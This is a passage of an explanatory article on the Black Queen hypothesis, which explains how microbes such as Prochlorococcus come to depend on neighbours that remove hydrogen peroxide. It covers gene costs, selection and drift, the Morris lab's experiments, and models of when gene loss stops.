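# The Black Queen hypothesis: how organisms, firms and AI systems come to depend on functions that others supply

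## The Black Queen hypothesis in outline

The Black Queen hypothesis is a theory in evolutionary biology, first developed for microbes, about how organisms come to depend on one another by losing genes. A microbe can benefit from losing a gene that slows its growth if its neighbours unavoidably supply what the gene provided. Its descendants then grow slightly faster than relatives that kept the gene, but they can no longer live without the neighbours. Morris, Lenski and Zinser (2012) proposed this in *The Black Queen Hypothesis* to explain why some of the most abundant bacteria in the open ocean have unusually few genes and lack defences that seem vital to them.

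The puzzle came out of Morris's doctoral research on *Prochlorococcus*, a photosynthetic ocean bacterium that survives only because other microbes clear hydrogen peroxide from the water around it. In *The ‘Helper’ Phenotype*, Morris (2011) speculated on the evolutionary forces behind such a lack of self-sufficiency.

A prototroph makes all the nutrients of a given kind that it needs, while an auxotroph cannot make at least one of them and must take it up from its surroundings. Ordinary *E. coli*, a gut bacterium widely used in laboratories, is a prototroph for amino acids because it can build all twenty from glucose and some mineral salts. Deleting one gene on the pathway to the amino acid tryptophan turns it into an auxotroph, which stops growing unless it gets tryptophan from outside. Growth on substances that another organism releases is called cross-feeding, and it is obligate if the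 recipient cannot grow without them. Such dependence is common in some places, including the human gut. *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities* (Hesse and O’Brien, 2024) estimates that 40 to 65% of human gut species make B vitamins and that the rest live on what those species release.

### What a gene costs and how a cell loses it

A gene takes energy to maintain and express even when it does nothing useful. The cell copies the gene's DNA before each division, transcribes the DNA into RNA and translates the RNA into protein. *Bioenergetics and the Evolution of Cellular Traits* (Schavemaker and Lynch, 2025) measures the energy for each step in molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, and reports that translation takes the most. This is because the cell makes so many copies of each protein. According to figures in *The Costs of Cellular Features*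 (2022), a cell the size of *E. coli* contains about 1,700 copies of the average gene's protein, and each amino acid in each copy takes around 30 ATP. Most of that is energy the cell gives up by building carbon into protein instead of burning it. Some proteins also use energy while they work.

What matters for evolution is the gene's share of the cell's whole budget. A single gene's share is tiny. Schavemaker and Lynch cite an estimate that a second copy of the median yeast gene would take about 0.005% of the budget. Many genes together, however, can take a considerable share. *A Comparison of the Costs and Benefits of Bacterial Gene Expression* reports that *E. coli* growing on glucose devotes 31% of its protein production to genes with no detectable benefit under those conditions, or about 22% after a correction for genes that back one another up.

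A cell can avoid much of this burden by switching the gene off rather than losing it. Chuang, Behringer and colleagues (2026), in *Reciprocal cross-feeding between bacteria can limit the emergence of metabolic dependencies*, grew *E. coli* for hundreds of generations beside a bacterium that releases adenine, one of the building blocks of DNA. They expected *E. coli* to lose its own genes for making adenine. None of the 40 isolates they screened had done so, probably because adenine from the partner had already turned the pathway down. One key gene was only a fifth as active as usual, and mutants without it grew no faster than cells that had it. Losing a pathway therefore benefits a cell only if the pathway remains a burden while its product is freely available.

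A loss-of-function mutation stops a gene from working. It can be a single changed letter of DNA that cuts the protein short, or a deletion that removes dozens of genes at once. A second mutation sometimes repairs a changed letter, but a deleted gene comes back only if the cell acquires a copy from another organism. This happens fairly often in bacteria and hardly ever in animals.

### Selection, drift and decay

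Mutations constantly break genes. A broken gene can spread through a population by any of three processes, and the Black Queen hypothesis describes only one of them.

The Black Queen hypothesis describes gene loss driven by selection. Cells without the gene reproduce faster because they no longer spend resources on it, and they replace the cells that have it. Koskiniemi, Sun and colleagues (2012), in *Selection-Driven Gene Loss in Bacteria*, tested how often this could happen by collecting 55 spontaneous deletions from 11 places on the chromosome of *Salmonella*. About a quarter of them raised the cell's growth rate or competitive ability in at least one laboratory condition. The team also grew unaltered bacteria for 1,000 generations and rebuilt six of the deletions that arose, each separately, in the ancestor. Two of the six gave gains of 4.7% and 3.2%, more than the saved protein can explain.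 The deletion behind the 3.2% gain had disabled the flagellum, the rotating tail with which the bacterium swims, and the saving probably came from no longer running its motor. Shortening the genome seems to matter little in itself in the laboratory. Lee and Marx (2012), in *Repeated, Selection-Driven Genome Reduction of Accessory Genes in Experimental Populations*, found that another bacterium, *Methylobacterium*, rapidly lost genes because it grew better without them, regardless of how much DNA was lost.

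Genetic drift is random change in gene frequencies. It is stronger when the effective population size is smaller, and this size is usually far below the actual number of individuals because past population crashes and other accidents reduce it. If the effective size is a million, selection cannot reliably remove a mutation that lowers reproduction by one part in ten million, so the mutation may spread by chance. In bacteria that live inside insect cells, slightly harmful gene losses accumulate because only a few bacteria pass from mother to offspring. Bobay and Ochman (2017), in *The Evolution of Bacterial Genome Architecture*, add that mutations in bacteria delete surplus DNA more readily than they add DNA, which removes genes that drift has disabled. Some bacteria living in insect cells have only about 140 genes. The smallest genomes of free-living bacteria in culture have around 1,300,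 according to Martínez-Cano, Reyes-Prieto and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes*.

A gene can decay even when losing it brings no benefit and the population is large. If its function has stopped mattering, cells with a broken copy do as well as the others, and damage builds up as fast as mutations occur. The best evidence comes from an experiment that Lenski started, in which twelve populations of *E. coli* have lived for tens of thousands of generations on glucose alone. Early measurements showed that they were losing the ability to use other foods, quickly and in parallel, which suggested selection. Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, measured growth directly, where the earlier work had measured respiration, and came to the opposite conclusion. After 50,000 generations,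 populations with a normal mutation rate had improved on other foods more often than they had declined, in 80 cases against 52. The heavy losses were in populations with defective DNA repair, whose mutation rate is about a hundred times higher, as expected if unused genes decay through mutation alone. *The Origins of Specialization* points out that the genes for building a cell out of glucose stayed under strong selection throughout, because the flask contained nothing that could replace their products.

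It is hard to tell from living organisms which process removed a gene. Repeated loss of the same gene in separate lineages looks like adaptation, but *Copy-number changes in evolution* notes that it can also happen when selection to keep the gene relaxes. Morris and colleagues argued that selection must have shrunk the genome of *Prochlorococcus* because its population is immense. Their argument is less secure now because a later study, *Genome reduction occurred in early Prochlorococcus with an unusually low effective population*, places the early shrinkage at a time when drift would have been strong. In all three processes, a supply from the neighbours makes the gene dispensable, so finding a dependent organism next to its supplier is weak evidence for the Black Queen hypothesis unless someone also shows that the loss was an advantage.

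### The queen of spades

The name comes from the card game Hearts, in which players try to score as few points as possible. The queen of spades is worth as many points as all the other cards together, so everyone tries to get rid of it, but somebody must end up with it. Morris and colleagues compare the card to a function that a community of microbes needs but that each lineage does better without, provided some other lineage still performs it. The name also plays on the older Red Queen hypothesis, which takes its title from *Through the Looking-Glass* and concerns species that must keep evolving just to hold their own against their enemies.

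At first, many cells in a community perform a leaky function, one that unavoidably benefits other cells as well as the cell performing it. A mutation then knocks out the function in one cell. The mutant still gets enough of the benefit from its neighbours, so it loses little and saves the resources the function used, and its descendants spread. Morris and colleagues call these descendants beneficiaries and the cells that still perform the function helpers. As beneficiaries multiply, they use up the spare supply, the amount beyond what users of the function need. Eventually, losing the function would harm another cell as much as it helps, and beneficiaries stop spreading. This is an example of negative frequency dependence, in which a type does worse as it becomes more common.

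The final mix of mutants and ancestors depends on which organisms are the helpers. If the mutant's ancestor is the only supplier, the two can coexist. If unrelated species supply enough and do not compete with the mutant, the mutant may replace its ancestor, leaving the whole species without the gene.

Morris and colleagues base the hypothesis on four conditions. First, making the product must take a lot of energy or some scarce nutrient, since otherwise an organism would save nothing by not making it. Second, only part of the community makes it. Third, enough of it leaks out for other species to use, which makes it a public good, meaning a product that also benefits others whom its producer cannot easily exclude. Fourth, the whole community needs it, so losing the function entirely would harm everyone.

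The hypothesis requires the function to leak, and this condition is the easiest to take for granted. *Vesicle-associated exudates from Alteromonas enhance growth and survival of Prochlorococcus in batch* lists several functions that do leak, including destroying toxins in the surrounding water, releasing molecules that capture iron, and digesting large molecules at the cell surface. Other products escape only in trace amounts. In *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities*, Ramesh, Fara and colleagues (2026) placed single *E. coli* auxotrophs among normal cells. On leaked amino acids alone, the auxotrophs took about three hours to divide, while their neighbours took one. When the experimenters added the missing amino acid to the medium, the auxotrophs divided slightly faster than their neighbours. Not making the amino acid therefore did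 save them resources, but too little of it leaked from other cells for them to benefit.

### Passive helpers and "shooting the moon"

In this account, a helper performs a function because its own survival depends on it, and becomes a helper only when others stop performing it. Morris and colleagues suggest that helpers may simply be the lineages that were slowest to change. Hesse and O'Brien count a trait as cooperation only if selection has favoured it at least partly for its effect on the recipient. They borrow an example from earlier work on social evolution, in which elephant dung feeds dung beetles, but elephants do not produce dung because it feeds them. Black Queen functions need not meet this test, so the helper and beneficiary need not be relatives, and the helper need not get anything back. The helper is not always harmed either, so "cheat" is often the wrong word for a beneficiary.

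If a product leaves the cell through transport proteins, mutations can reduce the leak. Helpers that leak less would then outcompete those that leak more, unless helping also brought some return. Helpers can't reduce the loss this way when the benefit spreads by plain diffusion.

Hearts also allows the reverse strategy, "shooting the moon", in which a player wins by collecting every card that scores. Morris and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in microbes, where a species that keeps one resource-intensive function will tend to keep others. If a gene uses one unit of iron, a cell that needs 100 units saves 1% by dropping it, while a cell that has already cut its needs to 50 units saves 2%. Each loss thus increases the benefit of the next, and beneficiaries become less like helpers. Over time a community would consist mostly of beneficiaries that have lost many functions, with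 a rare minority of helpers that hold many functions and have what Morris and colleagues call high "job security". They offer this as speculation. A first saving of 1% makes the next loss only about a hundredth more beneficial, so the effect must be weak at the start and could matter only in lineages that have already lost a great deal.

Two of their candidate examples concern basic nutrients. Nitrogen fixation, the conversion of nitrogen gas into a form that cells can use, is among the most energy-intensive processes in biology. In the oceans, fewer than 1% of cyanobacteria (photosynthetic bacteria) carry it out, although whole communities depend on it. *Pelagibacter*, another very abundant ocean bacterium, has lost the genes that convert sulphate into the reduced sulphur its cells need, and gets that sulphur from a compound that algae release. Chuang and colleagues have since challenged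 the nitrogen example, citing their earlier experiments in which bacteria living on a neighbour's fixed nitrogen grew more slowly than when they fixed it themselves, so a mutant without the genes would have gained nothing.

Biologists disagree about how much of microbial life works this way. Most bacterial species, perhaps 99.9%, have never been grown alone in a laboratory. One explanation is that they depend on neighbours that are absent there. Another, as Hesse and O'Brien acknowledge, is that laboratories do not yet reproduce the right physical and chemical conditions. Direct tests have typically found dependencies to be extremely rare, but they used species that can grow alone and nutrient-rich media that favour competition, so they were likely to miss the dependencies that would keep a species from growing alone.

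Four questions help distinguish one dependency from another. What does the organism save by giving up the function? If it saves nothing, drift or decay is the likelier cause of the loss. Who supplies the function now, and could the supplier withhold it? What stops the loss before the last supplier disappears? What happens when supply fails, given that a deleted gene is hard to recover? Morris and colleagues deal mainly with the first three questions. On the fourth, they say little beyond noting that the extinction of a rare but indispensable organism can destabilise a whole community.

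## Prochlorococcus and the bacteria that remove its hydrogen peroxide

*Prochlorococcus* is the most abundant photosynthetic organism on Earth. It lives in the sunlit water of warm, nutrient-poor oceans, often at more than 100,000 cells per millilitre. It has no catalase, an enzyme that destroys hydrogen peroxide in most oxygen-using organisms, although peroxide in the sea is most concentrated near the surface. Experiments have established that it needs neighbouring bacteria to remove the peroxide, but how it came to depend on them is much less certain.

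### Why detoxification leaks

Sunlight makes most of the hydrogen peroxide in seawater. Dissolved organic matter absorbs light and passes an electron to dissolved oxygen, making superoxide, which then reacts to form hydrogen peroxide (Schneider, Roe and colleagues, 2016, *Species-Level Variability in Extracellular Production Rates of Reactive Oxygen Species by Diatoms*). Rain brings more, and cells produce some during photosynthesis and respiration. The usual level near the surface is around 100 nanomolar. Hopwood, Rapp and colleagues (2017), in *Hydrogen peroxide in deep waters*, found up to about 3 nanomolar below 1,000 metres, where there is no sunlight, so some process must also make peroxide in the dark.

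Peroxide reacts with iron to form hydroxyl radicals, which attack the fats in cell membranes. Catalase prevents this by splitting peroxide into water and oxygen. Most cyanobacteria that have such an enzyme use catalase-peroxidase, a large enzyme that contains several iron atoms. Its gene is *katG*.

A cell cannot keep the benefit of this enzyme to itself. Peroxide has no electric charge and crosses membranes about as easily as water does. McCullough, Bowden and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantification of the coupled dynamics of marine microbes and reactive oxygen species* that a cell that destroys the peroxide inside it keeps the concentration there lower than outside, so more diffuses in and is destroyed too. This gradually makes the surrounding water safer for every other cell in it. A helper could stop protecting its neighbors only by letting peroxide build up inside itself.

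### The missing gene

None of the *Prochlorococcus* genomes that Morris and colleagues examined for their 2012 paper contains *katG*, but most genomes of its closest relative, *Synechococcus*, do. This could mean that *Prochlorococcus* lost the gene or that *Synechococcus* gained it. To find out which happened, they compared two family trees of cyanobacteria, one built from *katG* and the other from a ribosomal RNA gene, which biologists commonly use to trace descent.

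The two trees disagree in places because *katG* often moves between unrelated species and has even passed from bacteria to organisms with complex cells. But all the copies in marine *Synechococcus* share one branch, as they would if these bacteria had inherited the gene from a single ancestor. The explanation that requires the fewest changes is that the common ancestor of *Synechococcus* and *Prochlorococcus* had *katG* and that several lineages later lost it, including all of *Prochlorococcus*. Because the gene moves so readily, this reasoning cannot quite rule out that *Synechococcus* acquired it later.

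The same mobility supports a second argument. Many *Prochlorococcus* genes occur in only one strain, so the strains evidently pick up DNA from elsewhere. If *katG* were useful to them, some strain should have acquired it by now. *Pelagibacter* also lacks catalase, and in some surface waters the two together make up half or more of all microbes, so a minority must be keeping the water habitable.

### Experiments with and without helpers

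Morris, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Dependence of the Cyanobacterium Prochlorococcus on Hydrogen Peroxide Scavenging Microbes for Growth*, tested what would happen to the surface ocean without those microbes. At 11 stations in the Pacific and Atlantic, they collected surface water containing about 0.1 micromolar peroxide, filtered out the microbes, and left the water on deck for a day in roughly the sunlight that reaches a depth of 5 metres. Peroxide rose to an average of 0.8 micromolar, though this varied widely between stations. It hardly changed in samples kept dark.

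In the laboratory, 800 nanomolar hydrogen peroxide killed pure cultures of all three *Prochlorococcus* types that live in the mixed layer, the upper water that the wind stirs. In the one strain that the team followed closely, over 99% of cells disappeared within 48 hours. After a similar treatment, electron microscopy showed holes in the membranes of many of the remaining cells. When the team added *Alteromonas* EZ55, a bacterium that feeds on organic matter and has catalase, the cultures withstood at least ten times as much peroxide. The 800 nanomolar figure is a worst case because it assumes that a cell stays within a few metres of the surface, but losses were already significant at 400 nanomolar.

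These results left open whether *Alteromonas* was helping by removing peroxide or in some other way, such as releasing a nutrient. The team therefore started very sparse cultures, with about 100 *Prochlorococcus* cells per millilitre, in a growth medium that contained 200 nanomolar peroxide after heat sterilisation. The cells grew very poorly on their own. They grew well with *Alteromonas* present, and equally well in medium where *Alteromonas* had spent a day before the team filtered it out and added *Prochlorococcus*. The benefit disappeared when the team put 200 nanomolar peroxide back into the filtered medium, so any other changes *Alteromonas* had made to the medium were not enough to make the cells grow.

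A sparse culture is much more fragile than the natural population. At 100,000 cells per millilitre, a typical density in the ocean, 200 nanomolar hydrogen peroxide did little harm. *Prochlorococcus* removes peroxide too slowly for a few cells to protect themselves, but a dense population can lower the concentration somewhat. One strain at 100,000 cells per millilitre enabled another to grow from 100 cells per millilitre, though less well than *Alteromonas* did. But in seawater with a buffer that keeps generating peroxide under strong light, at about 400 nanomolar a day, dense pure cultures died, while cultures with *Alteromonas* survived.

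The evidence that catalase itself provides the help is weaker. Morris and colleagues disabled the catalase gene in three helper species, and on agar plates all three stopped helping. In liquid, two of the mutants kept helping, but they also kept removing peroxide, presumably with other enzymes. The third did not help, but it somehow raised the peroxide level above that of sterile medium, so this result is little evidence that catalase was needed. Purified catalase from cow's liver helped less than living bacteria did, probably because light destroys it and leaves toxic products. The experiments therefore strongly support the conclusion that *Prochlorococcus* depends on other bacteria to remove peroxide, which several enzymes can do, but they are only weak evidence that it depends specifically on catalase, the enzyme it lost.

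Bacteria also help *Prochlorococcus* by recycling nutrients. Weissberg, Aharonovich and colleagues (2025) grew *Prochlorococcus* with eight bacterial strains for *Models and co-culture experiments assess four mechanisms of phytoplankton bacteria interactions*. The two main effects they found were nutrient recycling and relief from oxidative damage.

### How much the loss saves

In their 2012 paper, Morris and colleagues express the benefit of losing a function as the share of a scarce resource that a cell no longer needs:

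B = (QA − QM) / QA

QA is the amount of the resource in an ancestral cell and QM the amount in a mutant that has lost the function. If the ancestor needs 1,000 units of iron and the mutant 998, B is 2/1,000, or 0.2%. (A second formula gives the cost of the loss.)

The 0.2% figure for *katG* is an estimate from the 2011 paper. The ancestor is extinct and can't be measured, so the team started from *E. coli*, which has about 1,270 copies of an average protein per cell. A *Prochlorococcus* cell has about a seventeenth of the volume, which suggests about 75 copies. From the composition of the enzyme, the gene and its RNA, they calculated that losing *katG* would save 0.2% of the cell's iron, 0.14% of its phosphorus and 0.05% of its nitrogen.

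Such a small advantage can still spread through an enormous population quickly. Suppose that iron limits growth and that a cell needing 0.2% less of it grows 0.2% faster. An ancestor that divides once a day has a growth rate of about 0.69 per day (the natural logarithm of 2), so the mutant's growth rate is higher by 0.002 × 0.69, or about 0.0014 per day. With that difference, the ratio of mutants to ancestors doubles every 500 days.

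The team put the world population at 10^25, which corresponds to 10,000 cells per millilitre in the top 10 metres of a quarter of the Earth's surface. Starting from a single mutant, the ratio of mutants to ancestors must double about 83 times before the two are equally common, and between six and seven more times before mutants make up 99% of the population. At 500 days per doubling, 90 doublings take roughly 45,000 days, or about 123 years. Population size hardly affects this result, because a population a thousand times larger would add only ten doublings, or 14 years.

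The calculation treats the ocean as a single well-mixed flask of constant size, in which a cell in the Pacific competes directly with one in the Atlantic. It also assumes that other microbes keep peroxide harmless everywhere throughout the sweep, so that lacking catalase never harms the mutant. Most new mutants with so slight an advantage die out by chance, but in such a large population the same mutation would keep recurring. The estimated saving assumes that catalase was an average protein in average supply and that iron was the scarce nutrient. If nitrogen were scarce instead, the advantage would be 0.05% and the sweep would take about 490 years. That is still very fast in evolutionary terms, so selection could have removed the gene even if the estimate is far off, though the calculation does not show that it did.

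### Rivals that help

*Alteromonas* may gain from helping *Prochlorococcus*, since bacteria of its kind feed on organic carbon that *Prochlorococcus* releases. Calfee, Bowden and Zinser (2025), in *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress*, tested helpers that have more to lose because they compete with *Prochlorococcus* for scarce nutrients. These were *Synechococcus* and two kinds of tiny algae, *Micromonas* and *Ostreococcus*.

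In one experiment, researchers simulated rain by raising peroxide to 350 nanomolar all at once. Pure cultures of *Prochlorococcus* fell to about 1% of their original number, although the survivors were growing again by day 6. About ten times as many survived with *Synechococcus* at its natural density. *Alteromonas* prevented any loss and removed nearly all the peroxide within a day. The researchers also simulated a sunny day by adding 800 nanomolar in steps. More than 99.9% of the *Prochlorococcus* cells died in pure cultures, compared with about 90% with *Synechococcus*, and *Alteromonas* again prevented any deaths. The algae gave similar partial protection in a slightly milder version of the test. In a separate test with a single large dose, heat-killed helpers gave no protection.

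The other bacteria protected *Prochlorococcus* less well, largely because they removed hydrogen peroxide slowly. Twelve hours at 600 nanomolar killed 99% of *Prochlorococcus* cells, even when the experimenters then removed all the peroxide, although the deaths became visible only after about two days. Bacteria that take several days to clear the water are therefore too late to save most cells.

In the ocean, the rivals' share of hydrogen peroxide removal depends on how many other bacteria have catalase, which nobody knows well. Calfee and colleagues estimated the shares by multiplying each group's removal rate per cell by its usual abundance. If every bacterium that feeds on organic matter worked like *Alteromonas*, these bacteria would do almost nine tenths of the removal. That is probably too high, since some of the most common ones lack catalase. If only a tenth of them worked like *Alteromonas*,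 the rivals would do slightly more than half. This second estimate assumes that all *Synechococcus* cells have the enzyme, and some strains don't.

When competitors of *Prochlorococcus* remove hydrogen peroxide from the water, they use nutrients to make the enzyme that breaks it down, and they also keep their most numerous rival alive. Whether this makes *Prochlorococcus* a cheat depends on which bacterium is helping it, since it competes with *Synechococcus* for nutrients but probably not with *Alteromonas* for food or energy.

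### When a little peroxide changes the winner

Peroxide might matter at levels far too low to kill a whole population. McCullough and Talmy (2026), in *Resource competition modeling suggests hydrogen peroxide determines competitive outcomes among oligotrophic cyanobacteria*, modelled *Prochlorococcus* and *Synechococcus* competing for ammonium, a source of nitrogen. In such models, the winner is the organism that can survive on the least. The minimum, called N*, is the concentration at which growth exactly balances death:

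N* = K × D / (M − D)

M is the maximum growth rate per day, D is the death rate per day, and K is the ammonium concentration at which growth reaches half its maximum. For *Prochlorococcus*, M is 0.63 and K is 5.19 nanomolar. For *Synechococcus*, M is 0.75 and K is 24 nanomolar. Both have a background death rate of 0.1. Peroxide doesn't harm *Synechococcus* in the model, but each nanomolar adds 0.002 to the death rate of *Prochlorococcus*. (The paper gives peroxide in picomoles per millilitre, which is the same unit as nanomolar.)

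Without peroxide, *Prochlorococcus* needs 5.19 × 0.1 / 0.53, or 0.98 nanomolar ammonium, while *Synechococcus* needs 24 × 0.1 / 0.65, or 3.69 nanomolar. *Prochlorococcus* can therefore draw ammonium down to a level at which *Synechococcus* starves. At 80 nanomolar peroxide, the death rate of *Prochlorococcus* rises to 0.26 and its ammonium requirement rises to 5.19 × 0.26 / 0.37, or 3.65 nanomolar.

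| Peroxide (nanomolar) | Ammonium *Prochlorococcus* needs (nanomolar) | Ammonium *Synechococcus* needs (nanomolar) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 3.69 |
| 80 | 3.65 | 3.69 |
| 100 | 4.72 | 3.69 |

At 80 nanomolar hydrogen peroxide, *Prochlorococcus* and *Synechococcus* are almost evenly matched, and from about 81 nanomolar *Synechococcus* outcompetes *Prochlorococcus*. Dense pure cultures of *Prochlorococcus* begin to die off only at 300 to 400 nanomolar, roughly four to five times that concentration.

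In the model, *Synechococcus* alone could protect *Prochlorococcus* only at more than a million cells per millilitre, and the sea rarely has more than 50,000. Bacteria like *Alteromonas* could protect it at much lower densities. At the model's rates, 100,000 of them per millilitre would keep peroxide below the tipping point as long as no more than about 105 nanomolar arrived each day, and 500,000 would do so up to about 525 nanomolar a day. With fewer helpers or more sunlight, *Prochlorococcus* loses its advantage and dies out in the model.

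The exact tipping point is doubtful, however. On a voyage from Hawaii to Australia, Morris and colleagues measured 75 to 150 nanomolar hydrogen peroxide through most of the mixed layer, so the model predicts that *Prochlorococcus* would lose in much of the water where it is abundant. This is partly because McCullough and Talmy chose to model strains that are highly sensitive to peroxide. They also left out other sources of nitrogen that *Prochlorococcus* can use, such as urea.

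Another likely reason is that the model makes deaths rise in proportion to peroxide. The 2025 experiments by Calfee and colleagues suggest a much steeper curve. Twelve hours at 400 nanomolar left 60% of the cells alive. If the death rate were proportional to the dose, 600 nanomolar would have left about 46%, but it left only about 1%. Growth seemed unaffected below 100 nanomolar. A rate that fits lethal doses will therefore tend to exaggerate the harm at low ones, and the true tipping point is probably higher than 81. Whatever the exact number, peroxide can make *Prochlorococcus* lose its lead before it kills the population.

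### When and why the gene disappeared

These experiments all used living strains that already lack *katG*. Nobody observed the loss, and today's dependence could have arisen in more than one way. Morris and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that the gene could have been lost through genetic drift. They also mentioned that losing it might have had an advantage unrelated to saving nutrients, since catalase in human skin cells produces another harmful form of oxygen under ultraviolet light.

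Researchers disagree about whether drift or selection shrank the *Prochlorococcus* genome. Zhang, Hellweger and Luo (2024), in *Genome reduction occurred in early Prochlorococcus*, argue for drift because one ancestral lineage accumulated unusually many mutations that replaced an amino acid with a chemically very different one. Selection normally removes such mutations, and their simulations could reproduce the excess only with an effective population of about 100,000 or fewer. They place this population collapse in a period when ice covered much of the Earth. Sun and Blanchard (2014), in *Strong Genome-Wide Selection Early in the Evolution of Prochlorococcus*, had argued for selection during the same stretch of ancestry. They found very few protein-changing mutations relative to silent ones, which suggests unusually strict selection.

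Whichever is right, *Prochlorococcus* had probably already lost *katG*, because the disputed period comes after the ancestors of strain MIT9313 branched off, and MIT9313 has no catalase either. Even if the loss happened during the collapse, drift need not have caused it. In an effective population of 10,000, chance outweighs advantages of about 0.01% or less, and the estimated advantage of losing *katG* is twenty times as large.

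A more serious rival explanation is that the ancestor had little need for catalase. The oldest branches of *Prochlorococcus* live deep in the sunlit zone, and the genus appears to have spread upwards from there. Morris and colleagues found less than 10 nanomolar peroxide below the mixed layer. In such water a cell might do without catalase even if its neighbours removed no peroxide. The dependence on neighbours would then have begun only when the ancestor's descendants moved up into brighter water.

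This explanation fits the loss of *katG* better than the losses that followed. MIT9313, from one of the deep-living branches, survives 800 nanomolar hydrogen peroxide without catalase. The types that moved to the surface do not survive that concentration, so they lost further defences as they moved towards more peroxide. That would make little sense unless something else was removing the peroxide there, as the Black Queen hypothesis supposes. Biologists have not established which genes were involved or whether losing them made the cells grow faster. The candidates include a gene for an iron-binding protein and others that give MIT9313 a thicker cell wall.

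In 2011 Morris and colleagues proposed testing the advantage directly by putting a working catalase gene into *Prochlorococcus* once the genetic tools existed. If the altered cells grew more slowly than normal ones in water where helper bacteria removed the hydrogen peroxide, that would show that lacking the gene is an advantage. The predicted difference is only 0.2%, so the two types would have to compete for hundreds of generations before the result was clear.

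## When gene loss stops: bacteria that share an antibiotic defence

Although *Prochlorococcus* lost catalase, other microbes kept it. The Black Queen hypothesis predicts that the loss of a leaky function will stop before the last helper disappears. The number of helpers that remain depends on how the supply of the function and the harm from lacking it change as helpers become rarer.

### Supply and cost

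Morris and colleagues expressed this in two formulas in their 2012 paper. The first adds up how much of the function reaches a single cell:

k = k0 + N1L1k1 + N2L2k2 + …

Here k is the total rate at which the function is performed for that cell, such as the rate at which peroxide disappears around it. The cell's own contribution is k0, which is zero if a mutation has knocked out the function completely. Each strain in the community adds a term: N1L1k1 for the first, N2L2k2 for the second, and so on. N1 is the density of the first strain, L1 is its leakiness, the proportion of its activity that benefits others, and k1 is the rate at which each of its cells performs the function.

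The other formula gives the cost of losing the function, C, as a fraction of the cell's maximum growth rate:

C = (kM − k)(μM − μ0) / (μM kM)

μM is the maximum growth rate, kM is the supply a cell needs to reach it, and μ0 is the growth rate with no supply at all. The formula is easier to read as two fractions multiplied together. The unmet part of the need is (kM − k)/kM, and the part of growth that depends on the function is (μM − μ0)/μM. If a cell gets 90% of what it needs, and would grow at half speed with nothing, it loses 10% × 50%, or 5%, of its growth. This assumes that growth rises in a straight line as supply rises to kM. Beyond kM, extra supply makes no difference and C is zero.

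Losing the function benefits a cell as long as B, the share of a scarce resource that the loss saves, is greater than C. For some functions, C always stays below B. If a function adds only 0.1% to growth but takes 0.2% of the cell's resources, cells do better without it even when no other cell supplies it, and selection removes it from the whole community. Helpers persist only if the function adds a larger percentage to growth than the percentage of resources it takes.

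### Where the balance falls

Suppose that B is 0.002, the estimate for catalase, and that a mutant cannot grow at all without the function, so μ0 is zero. C is then the unmet part of the need. Suppose also that a community made up only of helpers would supply five times what each cell needs, and that supply falls in proportion as beneficiaries replace helpers.

| Helpers' share of the community | Supply as a share of need | Cost of loss (C) | Net gain from loss (B − C) |
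|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500% | 0 | +0.2% |
| 40% | 200% | 0 | +0.2% |
| 19.96% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0 |
| 18% | 90% | 10% | −9.8% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | −49.8% |

Beneficiaries spread until helpers make up just under 20% of the community. They grow faster than helpers when helpers are above that share and more slowly when helpers are below it. This negative frequency dependence pushes the community back towards the balance from either side, but much faster when helpers are scarce. If cells divide once a day, the ratio of beneficiaries to helpers takes 500 days to double when there is a surplus of helpers, as in the catalase estimate. If helpers have fallen to 10% of the community, the ratio of helpers to beneficiaries at first doubles in about two days.

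By the time gene loss stops, the spare supply is gone. In the original community, half the helpers could die and every cell would still get two and a half times what it needed. At the balance, killing half the helpers cuts supply to 49.9% of need and halves the beneficiaries' growth. A larger initial surplus would also disappear. If an all-helper community supplied fifty times the need, beneficiaries would spread until helpers were about 2% of the community, and supply would again settle at 99.8% of need.

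Morris and colleagues expect the general conclusions to hold when growth is not linear, but the effects of a shortage could be worse. Peroxide does little harm to *Prochlorococcus* up to a threshold, above which it kills quickly. Near that threshold, even a modest fall in the number of helpers could kill most of the beneficiaries.

### When the helper is another species

In this example, the spread of beneficiaries eventually stops because each new beneficiary replaces a helper. It does not stop if the helpers are another species that does not compete with the mutant. Suppose such a species supplies twice what the mutant needs. As the mutant replaces its ancestor, the ancestor's term in the supply formula shrinks to zero, but the other species' term stays the same and covers the need by itself. C remains zero, and the mutant keeps its 0.2% advantage until the last ancestor is gone.

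The result would change if the mutant competed with the helper species for food, because the mutant's spread would then reduce the helper's numbers and so the protection the mutant depends on.

By the time gene loss stops across a whole community, some species will have lost the function completely. They are more vulnerable to shortages than a population that still has some helpers, because a shortage favours those helpers and their recovery restores the supply. A species with no helpers depends on the numbers of another species, which may rise and fall for unrelated reasons.

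### When helpers cannot survive

The worked example also assumes that helpers always meet their own needs first. A helper surrounded by beneficiaries then grows at nearly full speed while they run short of the product, so helpers can recover. If the product mixes so thoroughly that every cell gets the same amount, a shortage slows helpers just as much as beneficiaries. Helpers still bear the extra 0.2%, so they decline until none are left, and then the whole population dies.

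Zomorrodi and Segrè (2017), in *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies*, used game theory to work out when helpers and beneficiaries can coexist. They treated growth rate as the payoff that a cell receives when it meets another cell. To predict the payoffs, they used a computer model of the chemical reactions in *E. coli*, with one type that makes and leaks an amino acid and a mutant that cannot make it. They did this for all 20 amino acids at many levels of leakage, and found three main outcomes:

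- **Only helpers remain.** The mutant grows no better than a helper would in its place, so it does not spread.
- **Both types coexist.** Beside a helper, a cell grows faster if it does not make the amino acid, but beside a mutant it grows faster if it does. Game theorists call this a Snowdrift game, after two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift who would each rather let the other dig, but would sooner dig alone than stay stuck. The final proportions of the two types do not depend on the starting ones.
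- **The mutants take over and the population collapses.** This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which not making the amino acid is better whatever the other cell does. Eventually nobody makes it.

In the model, each amino acid has a leakage level above which the population collapses. A dependency therefore needs some leakage to form, but too much destroys it.

Nobody had measured that threshold in real populations when the study appeared. Published data show that *E. coli* tends to leak less of the amino acids that take more resources to make. This fits the model, although cells might retain those amino acids for other reasons. The model also tracks only the proportions of the two types and ignores changes in population size, which could alter the outcome.

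### Two types on one food

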